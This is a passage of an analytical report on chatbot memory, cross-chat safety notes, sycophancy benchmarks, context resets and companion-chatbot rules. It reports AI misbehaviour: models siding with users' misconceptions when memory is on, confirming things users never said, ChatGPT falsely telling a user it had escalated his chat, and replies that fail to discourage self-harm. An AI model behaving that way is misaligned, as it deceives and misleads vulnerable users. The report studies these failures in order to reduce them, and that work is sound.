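OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The company concluded that the summaries were generally accurate and focused on what mattered most.

The gap between the scores is a concern because a note can be about the right subject and still be wrong. An average of 4.34 could also describe very different sets of notes. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, about two-thirds of the notes could have scored 5 and the rest 3, perhaps for small errors of detail, which might be acceptable. But about 83% could instead have scored 5 and the other 17% scored 1, which would mean that about one note in six was badly wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the spread of scores, so this can't be ruled out.

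These scores also don't measure how often the system fails to write a note when it should. A system that wrote one perfect note and missed 99 crises would score 5 for both relevance and accuracy. The tests across several chats should catch some of those misses, but only if the real system, not the test designers, wrote the notes.

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong alert within a chat. The alert might affect one reply or one conversation, but a note that lasts 30 days could affect up to 150 conversations if the user starts five chats a day. For example, a novelist might draft a scene in which the narrator plans to attack his brother, and the system might record this as the novelist's own intention. When the novelist asks a week later what time his own brother's train arrives, ChatGPT could become evasive without explaining why.

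An accurate note can cause similar trouble if it leaves out context. A user may have described suicidal thoughts from ten years ago, or asked on behalf of a friend. Someone who was in danger on Monday may be fine by Friday and not want every sad remark treated as an emergency.

OpenAI's safeguards against this are the narrow scope, the expiry date and the rule that ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious concern. The last rule probably helps most, since a false note has no effect when the user asks about recipes. But it depends on the system judging relevance correctly, and the false note itself could make an innocent question look relevant, as with the novelist's train.

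OpenAI also tested whether the notes made everyday chats worse. Responses written with and without safety summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. This is good evidence that a note doesn't spoil unrelated conversations. It is much weaker evidence about people with a false note who ask an innocent question about a sensitive subject, because such questions would be rare in a sample of everyday chats. Those people might not notice the effect either, since someone who receives a vague answer about a medicine can't tell that a note caused it unless they also see the fuller answer.

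### Notes that users cannot switch off

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can read a summary of ChatGPT's ordinary memory, correct it, delete it or turn memory off. The page lists no equivalent controls for safety context. It says that even when a user has turned memory off, ChatGPT can still draw on context for safety in rare, serious cases.

The same exception applies to temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. OpenAI once promoted these in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* as a way to have "conversations without memory". Now, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, even a temporary chat with personalization turned off may use safety information from earlier conversations.

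A good reason not to provide a simple delete button is that people are most likely to want to remove a warning when they are in danger or planning to hurt someone, which is when it is most needed. Showing someone a file that describes them as suicidal could also upset them, particularly if they come across it months later.

But that is a reason to stop users from erasing notes at will, not to deny them any way to challenge one. OpenAI lets people appeal when it bans their account for breaking its rules. It could similarly tell users that a note exists, let them add a correction, and have a reviewer or a separate model reconsider the note. A correction such as "that was a scene from my novel" would be useful evidence even if the system didn't automatically accept it.

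Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, as OpenAI recommends, but the company doesn't say whether the answer would include a safety summary. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his conversation, so OpenAI has particular reason to make sure the chatbot answers truthfully. If it denied having a summary and then acted on one, a user who already believed someone was secretly watching them would have new evidence of that.

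### Keeping a record of a crisis

A note about suicidal thoughts is health information, and a short summary is easier to search, leak or misread than hundreds of pages of chat. The note adds little to what OpenAI already holds if the user has kept the original conversation, but it matters more if the user has deleted that conversation. For ordinary saved memories, OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory made from it. The company hasn't said what happens to a safety summary when the user deletes the chat it came from.

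OpenAI's main reply to the privacy objection is that it keeps safety summaries only for a limited time. Its published policy lets it store copies of temporary chats for safety reasons for up to 30 days, but it hasn't said that the same limit applies to the summaries. Without a stated limit, users can't judge how much privacy they are giving up.

Who can read a note matters at least as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI says trained staff review accounts that its systems flag, considering the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. These reviewers have limited access to user information and are bound by confidentiality rules. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. OpenAI hasn't said whether reviewers can see safety summaries or whether a summary can prompt a review. A note that only makes ChatGPT's replies more careful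 is a modest intrusion, but one that could contribute to a police visit would need much stronger protection against error.

Human reviewers would probably be slower than automated notes and worse for privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones. One former member felt as though her job had been to read people's diaries. An automated note can reach the next chat within seconds without a stranger reading the last one. Users may still say less about suicidal thoughts if they learn that ChatGPT keeps a record they can't inspect, and OpenAI has published no evidence on whether they do.

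## Limiting what memory keeps, including personas

OpenAI's safety summaries cover a few dangerous situations and expire. ChatGPT's ordinary memory is much broader. It can store a user's job, diet and favorite theories, and bring them into a chat months later. It can also store persona content, meaning text that gives the chatbot a character, a name or a relationship with the user. A developer who has made the model safer within each chat still has to decide what memory may carry into the next one.

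### How a passing remark becomes a standing fact

Most memory systems work in four stages. The software first extracts short notes from a conversation, then stores them, often merging them with older ones. In a new chat, it retrieves either the notes that seem relevant or all of them, then inserts them into the model's input.

Suppose a user writes after an argument, "Maybe my brother is tracking my phone," and the chatbot suggests a simpler explanation. Extraction might turn this into "User's brother tracks their phone", losing both the doubt and the chatbot's reply. Storage keeps the note long after the argument is over. Retrieval could bring it up when the user asks about a family holiday, and insertion then presents it to the model as background information, with little to indicate that it may be wrong.

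Role-play is especially easy to distort this way. "We've been married for ten years" is harmless in a story that the user and the chatbot are making up together, but a memory note that reads "User has been married to the assistant for ten years" omits the fact that the marriage was fictional.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described the first version, which gave the model a tool for writing notes that appeared in its input in later chats. The model mostly wrote notes when the user clearly asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the company added a background process in April 2025 that draws memories from past chats without any request, and rebuilt the whole system around that process in June 2026.

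Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 versions, and the rate at which ChatGPT followed users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These gains help someone planning a trip, but a system that follows preferences better will probably also be better at following "always answer as my husband". The tests OpenAI describes cover recall, preferences and keeping up with the passage of time, but not sycophancy, attachment or fiction that the system mistakes for fact.

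### Notes that lose the correction

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how memory changes a model's answers. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and ethics, a language model wrote a conversation, with up to four messages from each side, in which a user expressed a plausible misconception.

The researchers then put the question to five models. In some runs the model saw the whole earlier conversation, and in others it saw only what one of three commercial memory systems had kept from it. They call the benchmark MIST. Its main score counts the questions that a model had answered correctly with no context, and gives the share that it now answered with the user's mistaken option. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

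| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues report sycophancy rates up to 40% higher with memory. They must mean percentage points, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.6% with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0, about 25 times as high.

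The effect on factual questions was small, so most of the concern comes from the ethics questions. The researchers drew their dilemmas from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so the models were siding with the user against a broad consensus. This weakens the objection that personalization is supposed to follow a user's values. Still, it is harder to say that a model got an ethics question wrong than a medical one.

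When the chatbot in the original conversation challenged the user instead of supporting them, sycophancy on the ethics questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which seems to store some of what the chatbot said. With Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. A memory system could therefore discard the corrections that a developer trained the model to make.

ChatGPT's memory may have had the same weakness. In a 2025 post, Willison wrote that it left out the model's own replies. He welcomed this because a chat that had gone wrong was less likely to spoil the next one, but leaving out every reply also leaves out the good ones. OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, so the current version may work differently.

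Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to extraction, and on average their results support that. But insertion also matters. In a follow-up comparison, the standard set-up gave a rate of 31.2% on the ethics questions. Replacing the notes with the full conversation, still introduced as memory, cut the rate to 21.4%. Keeping the notes but presenting them as ordinary chat cut it to 20.0%. On those questions, how the software introduced the text mattered about as much as what the text contained.

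MIST fed each conversation to the memory system. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let AI agents, which are assistants that can use tools and keep their own files, choose what to save. They ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two personal-assistant programs. In each task, a simulated user worked a dubious claim into a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's notes.

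In one case, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything, a method the user called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. When it was later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalogue every item.

The later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because some questions tend to produce such answers even without a saved claim. Agents were also more likely to save claims they had accepted, which could exaggerate the difference. But when the researchers compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points.

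The agent also tended to strengthen claims when it wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the claim as a settled preference, a fact or a procedure, which gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. In 25.0% of runs, it dropped the information that the claim came from the user.

What agents saved depended heavily on the user's phrasing. On one of the two programs, they saved 23% of claims that the user voiced as passing opinions and 74% of the same claims when the user presented them as notes to remember. This suggests a high risk that agents will save personas, because a user usually sets one up with a standing instruction such as "From now on, you're Leo."

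Newer models fail much less often overall. On that program, Mao and colleagues measured a failure rate of 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Better models also save fewer bad notes, but the notes they do save still affect their behavior. Across the newest model from each of four developers, saving the claim raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

### Memories that turn up in the wrong place

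Even an accurate memory can do harm in the wrong conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a question along with 4 to 16 memories about the user. A judge model then checked for two failures: leakage, where an unrelated memory influenced the answer, and sycophancy, where the answer deferred to a stored belief when the question called for an objective reply.

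The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three replies went wrong. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the leakage questions and 59% of the sycophancy questions, while three models failed every sycophancy question.

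They also included 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using a memory, because a model could look safe by ignoring its memories altogether. GPT-4o had one of the lowest leakage rates, at 13%, but failed to make full use of the helpful memories 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly higher leakage rate, at 18%, but failed to make full use of the helpful memories only 2% of the time, so a model can be fairly good at both preventing leaks and using helpful memories.

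*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users. It tested for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and repetition of the same personalized answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, and more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than simple ones.

In one part of this test, the researchers asked about things the user had never said, to see whether the model would claim to remember them. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these false memories was 68 out of 100 without a memory system and 22 with Mem0. A user who tells a companion chatbot "You promised you'd never leave" may therefore be more likely to get a false confirmation when memory is on.

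Hu and colleagues suggest a reason. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found that memories received more than twice as much as the user's question, even after allowing for length. This fits the pattern, though high attention doesn't prove that a memory caused the answer. The memory systems also rarely returned nothing, so the model usually received several notes even when none was relevant.

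### Sycophancy and attachment are different outcomes

These four experiments all score answers. They can't show whether memory makes people more attached to a chatbot, because none of them followed real users, and simulated users don't form attachments.

Either outcome could easily occur without the other. A chatbot might remember someone's birthday, ask about their dog, correct their mistakes firmly and still become the only one they talk to. OpenAI's 2024 warning about dependence was only a forecast, and a single case such as Raine's can't show how much memory contributed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

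To test directly whether memory affects emotional reliance, researchers could randomly assign new users to the same chatbot with memory on or off and follow them for several months. They could compare how much time people spend with the chatbot, how much time they spend with friends, and how upset they get when the chatbot is unavailable. Memory might help some users, because a chatbot that remembers that a user's sister lives nearby can suggest calling her. Until a developer has such results, it shouldn't present a lower sycophancy score as evidence of less emotional reliance.

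### Saving less, and keeping the correction

The simplest repair is not to save the harmful note. Mao and colleagues tried this by giving the model MiniMax-M3 a strong instruction not to save the user's claim. On one program, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%. The later failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where the model had saved nothing (30.0%).

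The instruction probably did more than prevent some notes. From the published rates, answers in the runs with a saved claim must have failed about 53% of the time:

(35.3 − 0.772 × 30.0) ÷ 0.228 ≈ 53

Cutting saved claims by 8.6 percentage points should then have lowered failures by about 2 points, but they fell by 6. The remaining notes were also less likely to overstate the claim, which may explain some of the extra drop. A mild warning had little effect.

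Deciding which notes to block is harder than blocking them. Bensal and colleagues trained small models to predict which memories would turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and most did only modestly better than guessing. A rule based on subject matter avoids having to predict harm. It is much easier to recognise a note that the user says the chatbot is their partner than to predict whether a belief will later mislead the model.

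Anthropic uses a rule of this kind for other subjects. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't store information about topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics unless the user opts in, and then a notice appears each time it saves some. The rule protects privacy, but it could also remove useful context. If someone has told Claude about a past manic episode, memory on its default settings might keep their exciting business plan but omit the episode, which is the best reason to be careful with the plan.

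Another repair is to store the chatbot's correction with the user's claim. Bensal and colleagues tested two versions of this on Mem0, along with a warning to the model that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. The table shows how often each version led to a sycophantic answer and its accuracy on a separate test of useful recall.

| | Standard Mem0 | Warning added | Chatbot's replies included | Summary instead of notes |
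|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, ethics | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Sycophancy, science and medicine | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Useful recall | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't reduce useful recall. With summaries, though, the sycophancy rate on the ethics questions was still about twice that of a model given the whole conversation (6.1%). The summaries were about as short as the notes they replaced, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more text.

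Neither of the better methods is ready for a product. To make Mem0 use the chatbot's replies, the researchers relabelled them as the user's. The notes then often combined the misconception and its correction into a single muddled opinion attributed to the user. The other method, summaries, had no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up over months. The researchers suggest instead telling the extraction step to keep both positions and record who held each. They tested all three repairs only on Mem0.

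The timing of a correction also seems to matter. In MIST, when the user admitted the mistake during the original conversation, Mem0's sycophancy rate on the ethics questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the user took the claim back after the agent had a chance to save it, and failures on questions in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced failures more, to 30.3%.

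The two experiments used different systems, and MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in under a quarter of runs, so the second had less room for improvement. Still, it is plausible that a user who later changes their mind needs to change the note as well as tell the chatbot.

Oddly, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes after two rounds of editing. The agent may often have added the correction instead of deleting the claim, which would be further evidence for keeping a claim and its correction together.

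Labelling fiction as fiction would apply the same idea to role-play. A note could read "In a story on 3 May, the chatbot played the user's husband", which keeps the detail a later story would need. None of these experiments tested such labels. The main risk is that the label disappears when the software rewrites the note, as agents dropped the source of a claim in a quarter of runs. Storing the label in a separate field that the rewriting step can't change would be safer than relying on the wording.

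### Restricting what comes back

A developer can also leave the notes unchanged and retrieve fewer of them. Pulipaka and colleagues scored how similar each memory was to the user's question and dropped those below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But it also raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%, which is nearly the same as turning memory off.

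They also had a second model choose the relevant memories. This cut leakage to 31% with a much smaller loss of useful recall, but sycophancy hardly changed. That makes sense because a stored belief about investing is relevant to a question about investing. Restricting retrieval by topic can stop a persona from appearing in an answer to a tax question, but it won't help when a lonely user asks about loneliness.

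Telling a model to distrust its notes takes less effort. Among the fixes Mao and colleagues applied after the fact, having the agent treat every note as unverified produced the lowest failure rate, down from 36.3% to 27.8%. They didn't measure how many useful memories the agent then ignored. Hu and colleagues did check for that kind of loss when they tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model used them. The methods that improved scores most, by up to 20%, often made the model worse at recalling things it should have known.

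Users can keep a persona out of their other chats by confining it to a project. Claude gives each project its own memory, and ChatGPT offers a project-only setting in which chats outside a project can't draw on those inside it. Someone who keeps their role-play in such a project gets something close to retrieval by topic, though the people most attached to a persona have the least reason to confine it.

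### Expiry and deletion

Some remembered facts go out of date as time passes. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July, which ChatGPT should later change to say that the trip has happened. A memory of a persona, such as "Leo is my boyfriend", has no such date, so an automatic update would have nothing to correct even after two years.

A developer could make persona notes expire unless the user brings the character back. This would clear out abandoned games, but someone who talks to Leo every night would keep renewing the note. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories, the older part of ChatGPT's memory, stay until the user deletes them.

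Deleting a memory completely requires deleting the original chat as well. OpenAI also tells users to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place.

Even then, deletions can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, so a persona could return without anyone asking for it.

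Users also can't be sure they have found everything in memory. OpenAI says the memory summary may leave out details, and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may not show every factor that shaped the reply. A user could find no mention of Leo in the summary and still get replies influenced by a memory of him.

Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files that users can read, edit or delete one by one. But deleting a chat no longer removes the notes Claude made from it, whereas in the previous system it did. Someone who deletes an embarrassing role-play might assume it has gone, but they would also have to find and delete the notes.

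A more basic limit is that inspection only works for people who recognise that a note is wrong. Someone in the middle of a delusion will probably read "User has discovered a hidden pattern in prime numbers" and see nothing to correct.

### Acting as a companion and remembering one

The published limits on companions govern how a chatbot behaves rather than what its memory stores, and the clearest ones protect minors. Jones Bell and Richardson describe "persona protections" meant to stop Gemini from acting like a companion to young users, claiming to be human, or using language that simulates intimacy with them.

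OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sets similar rules for users the company believes are under 18. OpenAI had already blocked romantic role-play for these users, and it now says ChatGPT should not use any romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Neither announcement covers what memory may store, which could matter when a user's status changes. Suppose a 17-year-old keeps calling ChatGPT her boyfriend, and ChatGPT politely declines the role each time. If memory records "User calls ChatGPT Leo and considers him her boyfriend", the teen behaviour rules keep that note harmless. Once OpenAI starts treating her as an adult, those rules stop applying, but the note remains. A parent with a linked account can manage the teenager's memory settings, but switching memory off also removes everything useful in it.

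OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on memory don't document any limit on storing a persona, and they don't mention role-play, characters or relationships with the chatbot. Anthropic's rules come closest, because Claude never stores anything that breaks the company's usage policy and by default leaves out sensitive topics, which are listed as ending with "other similar areas". It is unclear whether these include a romance with Claude. Anthropic also lists "communication preferences" among the things Claude remembers, and these could include a request to be called "darling".

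OpenAI may have loosened its rule on remembering sensitive details. In April 2025, Search Engine Journal reported that ChatGPT wouldn't remember information such as health details unless the user asked. OpenAI's current help page warns instead that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

The companies may well have unpublished rules about personas. If so, users can't tell what to expect, and outside testers have no stated standard to check against.

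### One role-play, with and without limits

Nora has just moved to a new city. On Friday evening she starts an adventure story in which the chatbot plays Tomas, a ship's doctor who is in love with her character. Around midnight she steps out of the story and writes that Tomas understands her better than her friends do. The chatbot replies that Tomas is a character it is writing for her, and asks which friend she misses most. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and asks whether she should go to a colleague's birthday party or stay in.

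The table follows this invented case through a memory system with no special rules and through one that combines several of the repairs.

| Stage | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | "User is in a relationship with Tomas, who understands her better than her friends." | "User enjoys adventure stories. In one, the chatbot played a ship's doctor called Tomas." |
| Store | The note has no end date, and the software merges it with notes from later evenings. | The software marks the note as fiction, files it with the story and deletes it after 60 days without use. |
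| Retrieve | Tuesday's question is about company and staying in, so the note matches. | Tuesday's question isn't about the story, so the note stays out. |
| Insert | The note appears among the facts about Nora. | The note appears only if she returns to the story, with its fiction label. |
| Tuesday's reply | As Tomas, the chatbot says it would love an evening alone with her. | The chatbot asks how well she knows the colleague and suggests going for an hour. |

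The chatbot handled Friday's conversation well in both versions, so it would have passed a test of that conversation alone. The harm on Tuesday would have come entirely from the note.

A drawback of these limits is that the second version also discards the one remark that suggested Nora was lonely, so Tuesday's reply is friendly but doesn't take it into account. The developer could keep the remark together with the chatbot's answer, as in the MIST repairs, but that would mean storing something more private.

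Nora can also get around the limits without meaning to. If she misses Tomas, she can describe him in ChatGPT's custom instructions, the standing guidance that users write for the chatbot. OpenAI treats these as separate from memory, so a filter on extracted notes wouldn't affect them. Only a limit on how the chatbot acts would still apply.

Introducing the limits is hardest on people who already have a persona like Tomas. If the developer applied the new rules to old notes overnight, a character that someone had talked to for a year would respond as if they had never talked. Users attached to GPT-4o lost a familiar companion in a similar way when OpenAI withdrew the model. It would be kinder to explain the change in advance, let users keep a copy of their stories, and relabel the old notes as fiction before removing any of them.

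## Resetting, shortening or summarising the conversation

Limits on memory protect the next conversation, but someone already 300 messages into a harmful one needs a different repair. The obvious one is to shorten the conversation. A developer can set a hard cap on turns, suggest a break, move the user to a new chat, or use compaction, which replaces the older messages with a summary so that the conversation fits the context window. All of these except the break involve a context reset, in which the model starts again without some or all of the earlier conversation.

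The prefilling experiment by Moore and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a reset could achieve. Based on their figures, removing 350 earlier messages might prevent about a quarter of the failures to discourage self-harm. Even this estimate is generous, because the shorter version of each chat still included the message in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, which a real reset could remove.

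The model can usually reply without what a reset removes. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected ten people's complete conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. Only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on something from earlier, but when one did, the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. A search limited to the latest messages succeeded in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of those where the relevant message was much older.

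A developer who judged a reset by its average effect on replies would therefore see almost no harm. The distant message could be a joke or a recipe, but it could also explain a private code for self-harm, like the one in the Ash audit. The exact percentages may not hold for other people, because 73% of the messages came from two of the ten relationships.

### What the model still sees

The four interventions leave very different text in the model's input. The system prompt and the new message are there in every case.

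| Intervention | Earlier turns | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | None, once the user starts the next session | Remains, if the product has it |
| Suggested break | All of them | Remains |
| New chat | None | Remains, including any notes about a persona |
| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with the latest turns word for word | Remains |

In ChatGPT, a new chat may also draw on a safety summary if the system judges one relevant.

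A break may help the user a great deal, but it doesn't change the model's input. If the user sleeps for eight hours and returns to a 300-message chat, the model continues from the same 300 messages.

A cap on turns has the same effect on the input as a new chat. But a cap stops everyone at a fixed turn, whereas a product can choose to offer a new chat just to people who seem to need one.

Users can also bring the old conversation back themselves. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an interview study of women with AI companions, describes participants who kept their own files about the companion and the relationship, including "handover letters" that they loaded into new sessions. Some kept a persona and its records independent of any one model. For these users, most of the relationship continues after a reset removes the transcript.

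### Microsoft's caps on Bing

Microsoft limited Bing to five turns per session and 50 per day on 17 February 2023 (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). At the cap, Bing thanked the user, wrote "I've reached my limit" and asked them to choose a new topic, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*. Bing wouldn't answer again until they did, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*.

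Microsoft said it was responding to the model's confusion in very long sessions. It cleared the context at the end of each session so the confusion would not carry over. It also said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

The session limit capped how much conversation history the model received, while the daily limit capped how much each person could use the chatbot. Only the daily limit could restrain compulsive use, because without it a user could have gone through one five-turn session after another all night.

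Microsoft started relaxing the caps within a week. It said in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that it had imposed them in response to "a handful of cases" that internal testing wouldn't typically find, and that many users wanted longer chats back. It first raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). It raised them to 10 and 120 on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023) and to 30 and 300 on 1 June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

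There is little evidence that the caps worked. When Microsoft raised them in March, a company executive cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no figures on how often Bing had misbehaved before or after. By June, Microsoft allowed sessions of 30 questions, twice the length at which it had first reported trouble. The engineers may have used the time the cap gave them to fix the model, or Microsoft may simply have given more weight to the complaints, and the announcements are consistent with both.

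Later experiments suggest that even a five-turn cap would come too late to prevent some failures. In Salmani and Lewis's simulations, about half the replies were unsafe by the sixth turn, and the adaptive patients in Cheng and colleagues' study caused the first breach before turn five on average. A cap strict enough to prevent most of those failures would leave the chatbot barely able to hold a conversation.

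### Break reminders and the law

ChatGPT uses a much milder interruption. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT "nudges people to take a break" during very long sessions. The company didn't define "very long" or report whether people who saw the reminder stopped sooner.

OpenAI could test its break reminder by showing it to a random half of eligible users. Besides session length, it would need to measure total use over the following week and whether people returned to the same conversation that night, because someone can take a ten-minute break and then continue for hours.

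The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the operator of a companion chatbot to send a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction to any user it knows is a minor. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, with several exemptions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a January analysis of a bill to strengthen the law. As of that analysis, the bill would not have changed the three-hour interval.

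Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported that China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants without such interaction. Article 18 requires providers to remind users after every two hours of continuous use, in the chat or a pop-up window, to watch their time.

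Two law firms' accounts differ on who must get the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the measures for users who show signs of excessive dependence. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), puts it in a separate sentence that doesn't mention dependence, which suggests that it applies to everyone. A provider that shows the reminder to every user would comply on either reading.

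The final wording is slightly weaker than the December 2025 draft. It only requires a reminder about time, whereas Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the draft as requiring a prompt to take a break. Under other, stricter articles, a provider must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and can't prolong the conversation to keep them there. It must also offer a minors' mode whose settings include usage limits.

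Neither reminder rule requires the provider to end a long session, and both depend on continuous use. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March 2025. If both rules had applied to ChatGPT then, each would have required one reminder during a single 3.7-hour sitting. If he had split that time into two equal sittings, neither rule would have required any.

### When Claude ends a conversation

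Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, mainly because of its research into whether Claude's welfare might matter morally. It intended the feature for users who persist with abuse or harmful requests. Claude may end a chat only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when a user explicitly asks it to.

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The announcement doesn't give a reason, but the person would probably lose a conversation in which Claude could still point them to help, and their next chat would start without what they had disclosed.

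The exception depends on Claude recognising the risk. People in crisis can be abusive too, and after 50 insulting messages the model may give too little weight to one line about not wanting to wake up. A separate check for self-harm before the chat closes would be a sensible precaution.

After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but they can start a new chat immediately. They can also edit and retry an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the conversation. If the user edits their 40th message, the branch contains only the first 39 turns and the edited message. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long-running conversations.

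Branching could also repair a conversation that went wrong at an identifiable point. For example, returning to turn 59 would remove a bad reply at turn 60 but keep the earlier history word for word, which neither a new chat nor a summary does. The benefit might be modest, as it was when Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a single concerning reply. Most delusional conversations also drift gradually, so it would often be hard to tell which turn to return to.

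### What a summary drops and what it keeps

Compaction often happens without the user asking for it. As the conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the software has a model summarise the older turns, and later replies are based on that summary. In a very long chat this happens repeatedly, so each new summary may be partly a summary of the last one.

The founder in the earlier example has had three hours' sleep and has a worried sister and a resignation letter to write. A competent summary might read, "User is starting a business and plans to resign. Sister is unsupportive." It leaves out the lost sleep because that had little to do with the business, and it turns the sister's worry into an obstacle. The model then continues without a warning sign and with a false premise, and it can't correct either mistake from the original words because they are no longer in its input.

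Research on AI agents shows that a summary has to preserve a lot besides facts. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) lists the items that later work might need for each of 200 tasks, an average of 27.9 per task. Of these items, 38.4% are facts, 24.4% concern progress on the task, 20.7% are constraints and goals, and 16.5% concern how certain a claim is.

A summary could therefore keep every fact and completed step and still lose more than a third of the list. In an ordinary chat, the missing items might include the user's doubt about whether their brother was tracking them, or Claude's rule against giving precise diet figures for the rest of a conversation once someone has shown signs of disordered eating.

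Repeated compaction loses specific events more than general knowledge. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested what information remained after three rounds of compaction in ten conversations, including several about software projects. In a conversation about a data pipeline, accuracy was 65.0% on questions about general knowledge from the conversation but 19.2% on questions about particular episodes. A single mention of sleeping three hours is much more like an episode, so compaction may drop it.

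In the same study, training the details into the model's weights instead raised overall accuracy to between 73.8% and 87.3%. This method would be unsuitable for a distressed user, because it could preserve a delusion just as well, and deleting the delusion from the weights would be much harder than deleting a summary.

The closest evidence on false premises comes from the memory experiment by Bensal and colleagues. Using a summary instead of the whole conversation roughly doubled the number of sycophantic answers to the ethics questions. The conversations were short, so the experiment can't show what happens after several rounds of compaction.

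*ContextEcho* (2026) tested long coding sessions and found that compaction didn't reliably reset persona drift, a gradual change in the character the model presents. Inserting a short reminder worked better, and the effect lasted for up to 100 messages. A developer could add this reminder after each summary, though coding sessions are very different from conversations about suicide.

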